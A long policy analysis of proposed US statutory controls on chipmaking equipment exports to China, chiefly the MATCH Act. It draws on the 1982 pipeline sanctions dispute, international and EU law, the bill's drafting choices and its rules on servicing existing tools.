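The closest precedent began when Poland declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and, on 30 December, restricted exports of American equipment for a 3,500-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The order stopped General Electric from shipping rotors to the European companies building turbines for the pipeline's pumping stations. But some rotors had already arrived, and a French company held a licence to make more.

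In June 1982 Reagan closed these gaps. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies now needed US permission to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the equipment contained nothing American. Foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences also needed permission, regardless of when they had received the technology. The rules applied even to contracts signed before any sanctions existed. The Commerce Department estimated that the rules affected about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries. One German manufacturer stood to lose an order for 47 turbines worth DM 650 million.

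The European Communities sent Washington their legal objections in August. They argued that the rules had no basis in territory or nationality, and that pipeline exports had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States. The protective principle was unavailable because the US government had used its foreign policy powers, not the statute's separate section on national security. Reagan confirmed the foreign policy purpose in a message to Congress, saying the aim was reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982).

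The European Communities also said that the United States should have weighed European interests when it wrote the rules, because American courts might not be able to do so later. They pointed out that US law protected American companies from being drawn into other countries' boycotts in much the same way.

France declared in July that its companies must honour their contracts, and on 23 August it formally ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to complete and deliver its compressors. Three days later, workers loaded them onto a ship under police supervision. That afternoon the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from all dealings in American goods and technical data. Britain invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which allows the government to forbid compliance with foreign orders. Italy formally announced its position, and West Germany objected.

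More companies shipped equipment and received similar US orders. Reagan soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared that the full ban would cripple John Brown, a British company already in financial trouble. The Commerce Secretary estimated that the orders would cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

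Meanwhile, the dispute also reached the District Court in The Hague through a private contract. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver, saying that it had to obey the US embargo. The buyer sued.

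On 17 September 1982 the court ordered Sensor to perform the contract. It found that nationality did not appear to justify the US rules, because American ownership did not make a Dutch company American. The court also examined the protective principle, effects in the United States, and whether Dutch rules on conflicts between legal systems required it to apply US law, but none of these gave Sensor a defence (*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, 1992).

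Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had reached "substantial agreement" on limiting credit to the Soviet Union and signing no new gas contracts while they studied alternatives. Within three hours, France said it was not a party to any such agreement. It held that the sanctions were illegal and had to be lifted unconditionally. Companies had challenged the US orders in American courts, but the withdrawal made the immediate legal issues moot. The United States never conceded that its legal theory was wrong, and it kept the older rules on reexports and foreign-made products.

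### What has changed since 1982

A mandate for chipmaking tools would revive the main complaint about the 1982 pipeline rules. The United States would again override an allied government's decision about exports from that ally's territory, using technology as the link to US jurisdiction. That link would often be weaker than in 1982, because a single chip can now be enough, whereas the pipeline rules on foreign-made products required a licensing agreement, a royalty or some earlier promise to follow US rules. ASML also has no American parent, so the United States couldn't use the ownership argument that failed in The Hague.

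In other respects, the US position is stronger than it was in the 1982 pipeline dispute. BIS bases its chip controls on national security, so allies cannot repeat the European Communities' simplest argument against applying the protective principle. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict some of the same machines and so accept at least part of the security argument. The United States has also negotiated with both countries for years, whereas in 1982 it acted with little consultation. European leaders saw the pipeline as a way to depend less on oil-exporting countries, while ChinaTalk argues that the present dispute threatens particular companies more than any ally's national security.

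The most important difference from 1982 is the lack of protest. Dodge notes that Europe objected then, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not object to the 2022 foreign direct product (FDP) rules. Customary international law depends on what states accept, so their silence could help make the origin of technology a lawful ground for jurisdiction. ChinaTalk goes further and argues that the Dutch and Japanese have implicitly accepted FDP jurisdiction by letting the United States use it against smuggling through other countries.

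But an ally can accept a rule against smuggling in a third country without accepting it for exports from its own ports. In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, Suri (2026) points out that earlier FDP controls on chipmaking tools were narrower, and that the December 2024 expansion exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Neither government had much reason to protest a licence requirement that its companies didn't face. Voetelink warned in 2023 that the silence "can easily be mistaken for acquiescence".

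Dutch and Japanese controls are also poor evidence of consent to American ones, because each government adopted its controls under its own law and can change them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* similarly distinguishes continuing diplomatic alignment from a framework mandated by the United States. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2026 that it opposes the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders. A clear objection made before a rule applies is strong evidence against consent to it.

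Exemptions can prevent protests, but they don't give a rule a legal basis it lacks. Voetelink recommends that the United States explain how each extension protects its security, which he thinks would persuade affected states more than exempting a selected group. The United States would follow that advice if it explained the risk from each type of machine in its mandate. Such a mandate would be easier to defend than one with a single justification for every tool and every fab in China.

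### What trade law would leave to a tribunal

A government could also challenge the mandate under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. The GATT prohibits most export restrictions, but in certain circumstances it lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This exception could apply here if the restricted trade directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, or if the action is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

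The United States maintains that each country alone decides whether the WTO's security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It said members have wide freedom to define their security interests but must do so in good faith, and can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It also said panels decide whether one of the circumstances listed in the exception exists. In December 2022, other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough to qualify.

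A panel would probably accept that keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces is a security interest. It would then have to decide whether the tools indirectly supplied the Chinese military, or whether relations with China amounted to an emergency. The United States would have a better case for tools going to a fab that makes military chips than to one that makes chips for washing machines.

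Even a clear WTO ruling might change little. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals, so a losing government can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s during a case brought by Nicaragua, so the Netherlands would need a treaty giving the court power over this dispute, or the United States would have to agree to appear. Governments are therefore more likely to argue over whether the licence requirements are lawful in diplomatic notes than to get a judgment that settles the question.

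### Whether the rule would survive in US courts

American judges instead start by asking what Congress authorised. They presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 overcomes this presumption because it expressly covers reexports and the conduct of foreign persons.

The harder issue is how far the Act's authority extends. Under a long-standing rule of interpretation, courts should avoid reading an unclear statute in a way that breaks international law. A toolmaker could apply that rule to the Act's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and argue that Congress authorised only controls that international law permits. Dodge makes a similar argument about a sanctions statute with the same wording. He concludes that sanctions issued under it are invalid in US law if the United States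 lacks jurisdiction under international law.

Getting a court to accept this would be difficult. The Act exempts BIS's rules from most ordinary judicial review. A company can still claim that BIS exceeded its powers, but it must show that the agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In 2022 a federal appeals court read those powers broadly when it refused to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. That case concerned human rights, not jurisdiction over foreign machines, but it shows how much discretion judges give BIS. Private companies also can't sue the US government for breaking WTO rules. A company has a firmer right to judicial review after BIS penalises it, but few companies would want to risk a penalty to get a hearing.

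Congress could avoid most of this dispute by naming the machines in a statute, because US courts apply a statute even when Congress has clearly chosen to depart from international law. Opponents could still bring constitutional challenges, such as a claim that Congress had given the agency too much discretion, but a detailed mandate would weaken that claim. However, the explicit wording would also make it harder for the United States to deny any conflict with international law when other countries object.

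### Whether a Dutch court would honour it

A Dutch court would most likely face the question in a contract dispute, as one did in the 1982 *Sensor* case. If ASML refused to deliver a scanner because it had no US licence and the Chinese buyer sued, *Sensor* would give the buyer some support. But the judgment came from a court of first instance, and because it concerned American ownership, it didn't settle whether US technology or a security purpose could justify the rule.

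EU contract law now allows a court to apply another country's overriding rules if the contract must be performed in that country and the rules make performance unlawful. A contract to ship a scanner from the Netherlands to China isn't performed in the United States, but the court could still treat the threat of US penalties as a fact when deciding whether the seller has an excuse for not delivering. A contract that makes delivery conditional on export licences, including American ones, would protect the seller better.

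Dutch courts have continued to hear such disputes over Iran. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) discusses one about a contract to inspect pipelines, and Lester's *Amsterdam appeal court freight forwarding appeal* (2025) reports another about aircraft parts.

Those cases involve the EU blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96. It forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws named in its annex, bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for losses those laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. The EU adopted the statute against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The annex as revised in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, lists US measures on Cuba and Iran but not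 the Export Administration Regulations or any control on chipmaking tools. Under that version, ASML can obey a US chip rule without breaching the statute.

The Commission can add the chip controls to the annex without a new EU law if they apply outside US territory and harm EU interests. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council, then have two months to object and can extend that period. The 2018 revision took about two months from adoption to entry into force. The Commission would have to identify the US provisions precisely, because listing all the US export regulations would also forbid compliance with ordinary controls on American goods.

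If the EU listed the US rule in its blocking statute, ASML could face penalties in the Netherlands for obeying the rule and lose American parts for disobeying it. It might well ask the European Commission for permission to comply. The statute doesn't force a company to make a sale. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. If the Dutch government itself refused an export licence, the blocking statute would not help the buyer.

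Dutch courts could also limit criminal enforcement by refusing extradition. According to Export Law Blog, the US-Dutch extradition treaty allows refusal when the conduct took place entirely outside the United States and a Dutch court would not have had jurisdiction in similar circumstances. An executive who approved a shipment from the Netherlands might therefore avoid extradition but still risk arrest on a trip to the United States.

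## Writing the mandate: tools, factories, licence policy and deadlines

The MATCH Act would name the controlled machines in a statute, which would make the controls harder to challenge in an American court. According to ChinaTalk, the Act aims to write the core of the existing US controls into law and to bring allied rules into line with them. Congress has produced several versions since April 2026, and they differ on almost every drafting choice.

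### The bill's progress through Congress

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. His three cosponsors included Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democratic minority.

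A week later, Baumgartner asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to replace the entire text of his bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and it has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

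Supporters of the MATCH Act then looked for a larger bill to carry it. The annual defence bill was attractive because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner proposed adding the act to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the same month the Senate's managers planned to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their version, according to the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

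The combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December and runs to more than 4,000 pages. According to Stan, the House and Senate drafts had identical language on export controls. The MATCH Act was still awaiting a vote on 9 December 2026.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee substitute, 20 April | Defence bill, 8 December, as reported |
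|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools controlled countrywide** | All DUV immersion machines; three named groups of etch and deposition tools; everything that already needs a countrywide licence; classes 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless the agencies remove an item | DUV immersion machines and the same three groups; everything that already needs a countrywide licence; class 3B993 unless the agencies remove an item | Items already under a countrywide presumption of denial; classes 3B001 and 3B002; from 3B993, only lithography machines | Advanced chipmaking equipment, including several tools China can now buy |
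| **Named chipmakers** | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | Not reported |
| **Licensing policy** | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| **Servicing at covered fabs** | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, no policy set | Licence |
| **Deadline for allies** | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
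| **Waiver** | One, up to 90 days | One, up to 90 days | One, up to 60 days | Not reported |
| **Foreign-owned fabs in China** | Exempt if they existed at enactment | Exempt from countrywide controls if they existed at enactment | Exempt if they existed at enactment | Exempt |
| **Expiry** | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

CXMT and YMTC are China's leading makers of DRAM and NAND flash. The December deadline is the same as in the original House bill, but other terms are looser. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who had urged Congress to suspend the allies' exemption, called the December text softer than the original but said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that can go to China today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

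### Countrywide and facility-based controls

All three April texts restrict both specific tools and specific factories. Tools on a short list would need a licence for any fab in China, whatever it makes. For fabs that the bill singles out, almost any item from an American or allied supplier would need one. An immersion scanner would need a licence even if it was going to a car-chip factory, while an ordinary cleaning tool would need one only if the buyer's factory was on the government's list.

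FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a harder line on China, favours countrywide rules because Beijing can use front companies to get around company lists. A countrywide rule is also simpler to follow, because the seller doesn't have to find out what a factory makes, who owns it or whether a bridge connects it to the advanced fab next door. The rule also still works if the buyer changes its plans after delivery. The surge in Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i fits this argument, though nobody has shown how many of those machines ended up making advanced chips.

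FDD Action also argues that company lists put American toolmakers at a disadvantage to Dutch and Japanese ones. This is an argument for common rules, and a facility-based control would address the disadvantage equally well if every supplier country adopted the same list of fabs.

A countrywide control also burdens fabs that never try to make advanced chips, which makes it harder to justify under international law. A facility-based control leaves those fabs alone but requires good, current intelligence about each factory. The MATCH Act's combination of the two makes sense for tools that are hard to replace and easy to misuse. A drafter who wanted a narrower law could keep immersion lithography on the countrywide list and control everything else by facility.

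The facility-based part covers every "applicable item", which means anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. This includes foreign goods with any controlled US content at all, and goods containing a chip presumably made with US technology. A Dutch forklift or office printer with a controller chip would qualify. The broad wording stops suppliers from relabelling a spare part as general hardware, and it covers the gases, chemicals and software that a fab depends on but that no list of tools would catch. However, the government would have to spend some of its enforcement time on items, such as printers, that are not specific to chipmaking. Limiting the definition to chipmaking equipment, parts, materials and software would lose little.

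### A fixed list of tools or a yearly review

Each April text sets a minimum list of tools and gives the agencies a test for adding more. Under the House bill's test, a tool qualifies if no country of concern makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. (The countries of concern include Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, but the provisions on fabs matter mainly for China.) The reasoning is that denying China a machine it can already make well would mostly shift the sale to a Chinese toolmaker.

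The Senate bill defines "high volume" and "comparable", which the House bill leaves undefined. Volume is sufficient when production could meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. Capabilities are comparable when makers of advanced chips outside those countries would be indifferent between the two tools or would prefer the Chinese one, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

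If fabs in the countries of concern wanted 400 machines of a certain type each year, Chinese toolmakers would have to produce at least 300 for the controls on that type to end. A chipmaker in Taiwan or the United States would also have to consider them as good as the leading brand. The tool would stay under control if China made 350 inferior machines or 200 excellent ones. Chinese toolmakers had about a tenth of their home market in 2023, so few types of tool would pass both tests soon, although that share is an average across the whole market and varies widely between types.

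The Senate's benchmark is based on what an advanced chipmaker abroad would choose, but many of the affected buyers are Chinese fabs making simple chips. A Chinese etching tool may be good enough for them. The control would then push those fabs toward Chinese suppliers, which the test is supposed to prevent. A drafter could fix this by applying the test separately to advanced and ordinary production, though that would lead to more argument over the evidence.

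Both bills also base the general test on China's ability "as of the date of the enactment", so a tool would stay covered by that test even if a Chinese company matched it two years later. The yearly review would therefore serve mainly to add tools. The substitute omits those words from its test, so the agencies could drop a tool once China can make it.

The minimum list matters more than the test for the first few years because it applies whatever the review finds. The House bill's list covers all DUV immersion machines "regardless of overlay" (how accurately one layer lines up with the next). It also covers tools for etching and filling the vertical connections in stacked chips, cryogenic etchers (which cut deep holes at very low temperatures), and equipment for depositing cobalt. Class 3B993, the group of tools with both advanced and ordinary uses, is included too, except for any items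 the agencies remove.

The substitute no longer names the etch and deposition tools and keeps only part of 3B993's lithography entry. But it removes one of that entry's technical limits, so it covers more scanners. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a reduced version of the bill still contained a new countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* pointed out that the concession on cryogenic etchers in an unpublished revision was smaller than it seemed. BIS already restricts those tools when they are bound for advanced-node fabs, so the change mainly spared sales to other factories.

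With a fixed list, toolmakers and allied governments know what is covered, and officials can't trade an item away in a negotiation, but the list becomes outdated. The substitute ties its classes to the EAR as they stood on 1 January 2026. This prevents BIS from narrowing the law by editing its own control list, but it also means that a new kind of machine can be added only through the review. The review puts some pressure on the agencies, because they must explain to Congress why they left out certain candidate tools and certify that they have no information suggesting that those tools qualify.

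One clause in the substitute would add tools that allies already restrict to the minimum list. It would cover any tool for which an allied supplier country, on the day the Act took effect, required a licence for any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial. If only Japan restricted a machine in this way, the Netherlands and the United States would have to restrict it too.

### Complete machines or their components

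If a law controlled only finished machines, Chinese toolmakers could buy the difficult parts and build the rest, so all three April texts cover components. The substitute directs the agencies to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, radio-frequency power generators and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by electric charge. The texts also treat Chinese toolmakers' factories like advanced fabs, so nearly everything shipped to them would need a licence.

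Components are harder to police than lithography scanners. A scanner weighs many tonnes, only a handful of companies could have made it, and the maker's own staff have to install it. Lasers and power generators have many makers and many ordinary buyers, and distributors can resell them.

They also raise the number of governments involved. An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the countries of concern that produces the covered equipment, including components. Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners, would need matching controls by the same deadline as the Netherlands. So might Singapore, Malaysia or any other country with a factory that makes a listed part, even if it is not a US military ally. A drafter could avoid this by giving allied governments longer to match the controls on parts than on machines.

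Besides claiming jurisdiction over a Dutch scanner directly, the United States could forbid the use of American parts in scanners bound for China. For example, ASML builds light sources in California, and BIS could allow their export only if they don't go into a machine for a Chinese fab. This method has a firmer basis in international law, but it gives the toolmaker a stronger reason to find another supplier. The House and Senate bills allow either method or both. The substitute adds a third, which is to delete the exemptions that BIS gave to allied countries in its own rules. Because the substitute also requires a countrywide result, BIS would have to close the gaps that deletion alone would leave.

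### Named companies or a test of what a fab makes

A drafter can identify the restricted factories by owner or by output. The owner is easier to check, because a parts supplier in Osaka can look up SMIC but can't see whether a production line is making 14 nm or 28 nm chips. Naming the company also covers its ordinary fabs, which could lend tools or engineers to the advanced ones. But companies can sell a plant, create a new subsidiary or change their name faster than legislators can amend a statute.

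A test based on what a factory produces still applies when production moves elsewhere. All three April texts use such a test, based on BIS's definition of an advanced-node chip, and also name specific companies. The House bill's opening declaration lists 15 Chinese companies, including ten toolmakers, but has no legal effect. The operative part names Huawei and Hua Hong, covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to a 2023 defence law, and includes all Chinese toolmakers as a class.

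The House bill also covers any facility that "is or ever has been" owned or controlled by these companies. It extends to facilities belonging to any entity that has a joint venture, research or technology transfer agreement, or similar arrangement with them. The Senate bill has a similar clause on partners but leaves out the words about past ownership.

Taken literally, these clauses apply far beyond China. Under the House bill, a plant in Europe that SMIC sold years ago would permanently remain a covered facility. Under either bill, a German company's own factories in Germany could qualify if the company had a research agreement with Huawei. Both bills would prohibit exports to "any covered facility" from a country that had failed to match US rules, and neither limits that prohibition to facilities in China. Congress probably doesn't intend to stop Dutch machines from going to Germany, but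 toolmakers and their lawyers would have to plan for the literal text. The House clause on partners also refers to the wrong paragraph, the one that defines "export". A court would probably correct the mistake, but only after someone had litigated it.

The substitute is much narrower. It drops the clause on partners and past owners and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, whose factories would be covered only if they made advanced-node chips. It still names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC but adds the condition that US controls on a buyer or use already applied on 1 January 2026. It isn't clear whether this condition applies to the company or the individual factory. If it applies to the factory, an SMIC factory under no such control on that date would not be covered until it made advanced-node chips.

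An ownership threshold would be a simpler way to deal with affiliates. BIS set one at 50% in its ownership rule, which it has since suspended. Owners could avoid such a threshold by holding 49%, but adding a test of actual control would catch most of those cases without covering every research partner.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Some advanced factories in China belong to companies from countries whose support the United States wants. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. Cutting these factories off from tools and servicing would hurt South Korean companies and disrupt the world's supply of memory, with less effect on China's own chipmakers.

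All three April texts therefore exclude these fabs from countrywide controls on two conditions. The fab must have existed when the Act became law, and its owner and operator must still be a company that, like its ultimate parent, is based outside the countries of concern. If Samsung sold its plant to a Chinese buyer, the exemption would end. The cut-off date stops investors from building new foreign-owned fabs to get around the law. It leaves open whether a large new building at an existing site would qualify, since a company could argue that the facility was already there. It is also unclear whether a joint venture with a Chinese partner would qualify, because the texts set no minimum foreign share.

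A new foreign-owned fab that made advanced-node chips would be a restricted facility under the House bill and the substitute, just as a Chinese fab would. The Senate's production test counts only fabs whose owner, operator or ultimate parent is based in a country of concern, so the same fab would need licences for tools on the countrywide list but not for ordinary equipment.

The exemption also has a drafting problem. It excludes "exports" to these fabs, and all three texts use the definition of that word in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods leaving the United States. Shipments between two foreign countries are "reexports", so a strict reader could conclude that an American etcher for Samsung's plant was exempt while a Dutch scanner for the same plant was not. That would defeat the law's purpose of treating American and allied toolmakers alike. Adding "reexports, in-country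 transfers and servicing" to the exclusion would solve the problem.

None of this removes existing controls. BIS could still restrict a foreign-owned fab under its current powers, and transferring a machine from the fab to a Chinese company could require a separate licence.

### Denial or a presumption of denial

Both original bills require a policy of denial for the listed tools and for anything sent to a covered fab. The substitute requires a presumption of denial, which leaves BIS some room to approve an unusual case. It also requires a licence for servicing, but its main provisions set no standard for reviewing those applications.

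The high approval rate for sales to SMIC under case-by-case review helps explain the stricter policy of denial. But that policy leaves almost no room to approve a part that prevents a chemical leak, or a sale that would keep a hospital supplier running. None of the April texts contains a general waiver for such situations.

The substitute is inconsistent on licence policy. An allied country can satisfy it by adopting a presumption of denial, but if the country doesn't, the United States must impose controls "prohibiting" exports to the restricted fabs. Either the drafters meant the fallback to be harsher than the standard for allies, or they changed the policy in one place and missed it in another.

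### From the first review to reimposition

The Act would start a countdown on the day the President signed it.

| Step | House bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies identify the tools and fabs | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Agencies tell Congress how talks with allies are going | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Agencies certify that allies have matched the controls, or list those that haven't | Day 150 | Day 240 |
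| Latest date with a waiver | Day 240 | Day 300 |

Talks with allies would begin at once, before the agencies have settled the list. After that, allied governments would have 90 days before the deadline under the House bill, or 150 under the substitute. If the President signed on 31 December 2026, the House bill's 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the substitute's 240-day deadline on 28 August.

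The case for the shorter period is that Chinese fabs would use any delay to stockpile. The waiver provisions in all three texts mention that risk. Before granting extra time, the agencies would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling and certify that an allied government was taking concrete steps toward its own controls. Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a supporters' guide, treats the firm deadline as the source of the bill's pressure on allies. But if a willing government can't meet the deadline under its own lawmaking procedures, the US would impose its controls even though allied ones were on the way.

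At the deadline the United States must also tighten its own rules to cover American versions of all the listed tools and all the restricted fabs in China. Allies meet the requirement if they have adopted the same controls or others with "the same practical effect". The agencies judge this, and they could accept a government that refuses nearly every licence application under its existing law, even if it has not copied the American list.

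The bills set different defaults. In the House bill and the substitute, US controls follow unless the agencies certify that every supplier country has adopted matching controls. In the Senate bill, they follow for a particular country only after the agencies certify that it hasn't adopted the controls, that diplomacy has failed, and that further delay would materially undermine US security. Under the Senate bill, an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government could say that talks were still going on and withhold the certification. The House approach is harder to evade, but the agencies could still limit its reach, because its countrywide controls on allied tools apply only to exports from countries the agencies list as holdouts.

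Under the House approach, if even one supplier country fails to match, the new US licence requirement for servicing applies to any covered machine in a restricted fab, including one serviced by a company from a country that had fully complied. The Senate bill avoids this problem by limiting the requirement to items under the jurisdiction of the country that failed. That is fairer to governments that cooperate and gives each a reason to act without waiting for the others.

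Once an ally adopts matching controls, the agencies may end or change the American controls on goods from that country. If they later find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, they must restore the American ones within 60 days. The substitute adds that a government can weaken a control "through licensing administration policies or practices", which covers a country that keeps the rule but starts approving most licence applications. It also requires evidence and a monitoring plan before the American controls end.

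Longer deadlines created at least one error. Under the House bill, a report certifying that licence requirements are in place is due 30 days after the ordinary deadline, on day 180. The substitute moved the deadline to day 240 but left the report on day 180, so the agencies might have to certify controls that nobody yet had to adopt. The June amendment kept the same dates. It also required consultation with allies on the list and allowed the agencies to keep certifications confidential, changes that allies might welcome. Confidentiality could help a government that doesn't want to be seen giving in to Washington, but it would also make the agencies' judgement harder for others to check.

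The House versions expire five years after enactment. An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a list that new technology may have made outdated. Chinese fabs and reluctant governments would also know how long they had to wait. BIS could keep similar rules in force afterwards under its general powers, but it would no longer have to.

### A statute or agency discretion

BIS already has the power to do most of what the MATCH Act requires. It could delete the allied exemptions, add fabs to the Entity List and send letters to toolmakers, as the Commerce Department did over Hua Hong in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill's biggest change is that it shifts authority from the executive branch to Congress.

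Supporters want that shift because an administration can undo its own rules. The closest precedent is the suspension of the rule on half-owned companies, which was part of a deal with Beijing over rare earths. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also noted that the Trump administration had loosened some technology restrictions, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China. Democrats pressed President Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If the controls were in a statute, the President could not offer Beijing weaker ones than Congress had set. BIS could still impose stricter controls, a power the Senate bill expressly preserves.

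This argument has more support among lawmakers than in the White House. Semafor reported that three conservative groups had urged House leaders to keep the MATCH Act and the two chip bills in the defence package, and that the White House opposed the bills. A president has reason to want to keep control over the decision, because easing export controls is one of the few things the United States can offer quickly in return for Chinese concessions. If Beijing retaliated against the Act by cutting off a critical mineral, the President couldn't lift the statutory controls to restore the supply, since the waiver only postpones the deadline for allies. Being unable to concede can help a negotiator, but only if the other side wants a deal badly enough to accept less.

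Mistakes in statutes are also slow to fix. BIS can correct a wrong threshold in weeks, but a mistaken cross-reference in the MATCH Act, or an exemption that covers exports but omits reexports, could need another act of Congress. It would probably be best for Congress to set the purpose, the minimum list and the default outcome, and for BIS to write the technical limits and add new tools. The substitute comes closer to this than the bills it followed, although its minimum list still depends on BIS's classifications as they stood on a particular date.

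Even under a detailed statute, executive branch officials would still decide which fabs make advanced chips, whether an ally's rules have the same practical effect and which licence applications overcome a presumption. The substitute also states that nothing in the Act directs the agencies to enact unilateral controls that allies' policies don't match in practical effect. This provision is probably meant to protect American toolmakers from facing stricter rules alone, but a reluctant administration could cite it as a reason to do nothing until allies acted.

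The courts would also do little to make the agencies act, because the House versions carry over the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from most judicial review. If BIS missed the deadline or accepted a weak allied rule as equivalent, an American toolmaker losing sales to Tokyo Electron would have little chance of changing that in court. Congress would have to force the change itself, through hearings, the budget or another law.

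## Requiring a licence to service machines already in China

A ban on new tools would not stop Chinese fabs from using the ones they already have. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that they own several hundred DUV immersion scanners. Those scanners will keep printing chips as long as someone can repair them, so the December 2026 text of the MATCH Act requires a licence for servicing as well as for sales. A servicing rule is harder to write than an export ban because a repair may not involve an export.

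### What keeps the machines running

Heat, vibration and wear keep putting a scanner out of calibration, so the toolmaker's on-site engineers recalibrate it and replace parts before they fail. In July 2024, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed that the company still had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce.

Most of them are not Dutch. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors as well. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands or elsewhere for some of the harder jobs. Its scanners also need specialised maintenance from the company about every six months, according to an expert cited in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

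The light source wears out more predictably than any other part. It is a laser that makes 193 nm light by firing electric pulses through a gas containing argon and fluorine. It comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the optics. ASML provides the software, and its engineers abroad can read a machine's fault data and tell the local team what to adjust.

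The plasma that cuts the wafer in an etching machine also erodes the inside of the chamber, so fabs regularly need replacement parts. These normally come from the machine's manufacturer, but unauthorised copies are common.

The table lists these needs alongside the substitutes a Chinese fab might use. It draws on ChinaTalk and on Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

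| What the machine needs | Usual supplier | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Daily calibration and repair | Chinese engineers working for the toolmaker or a subcontractor | The same engineers, rehired |
| Specialist work on scanners | ASML, partly with staff from abroad | Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists |
| Lasers | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Beijing RSLaser |
| Optics | Zeiss | Parts from dismantled scanners |
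| Wafer stages and sensors | ASML | Dismantled scanners and grey-market suppliers |
| Etching and deposition parts | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Unauthorised copies |

### How a repair can escape US law

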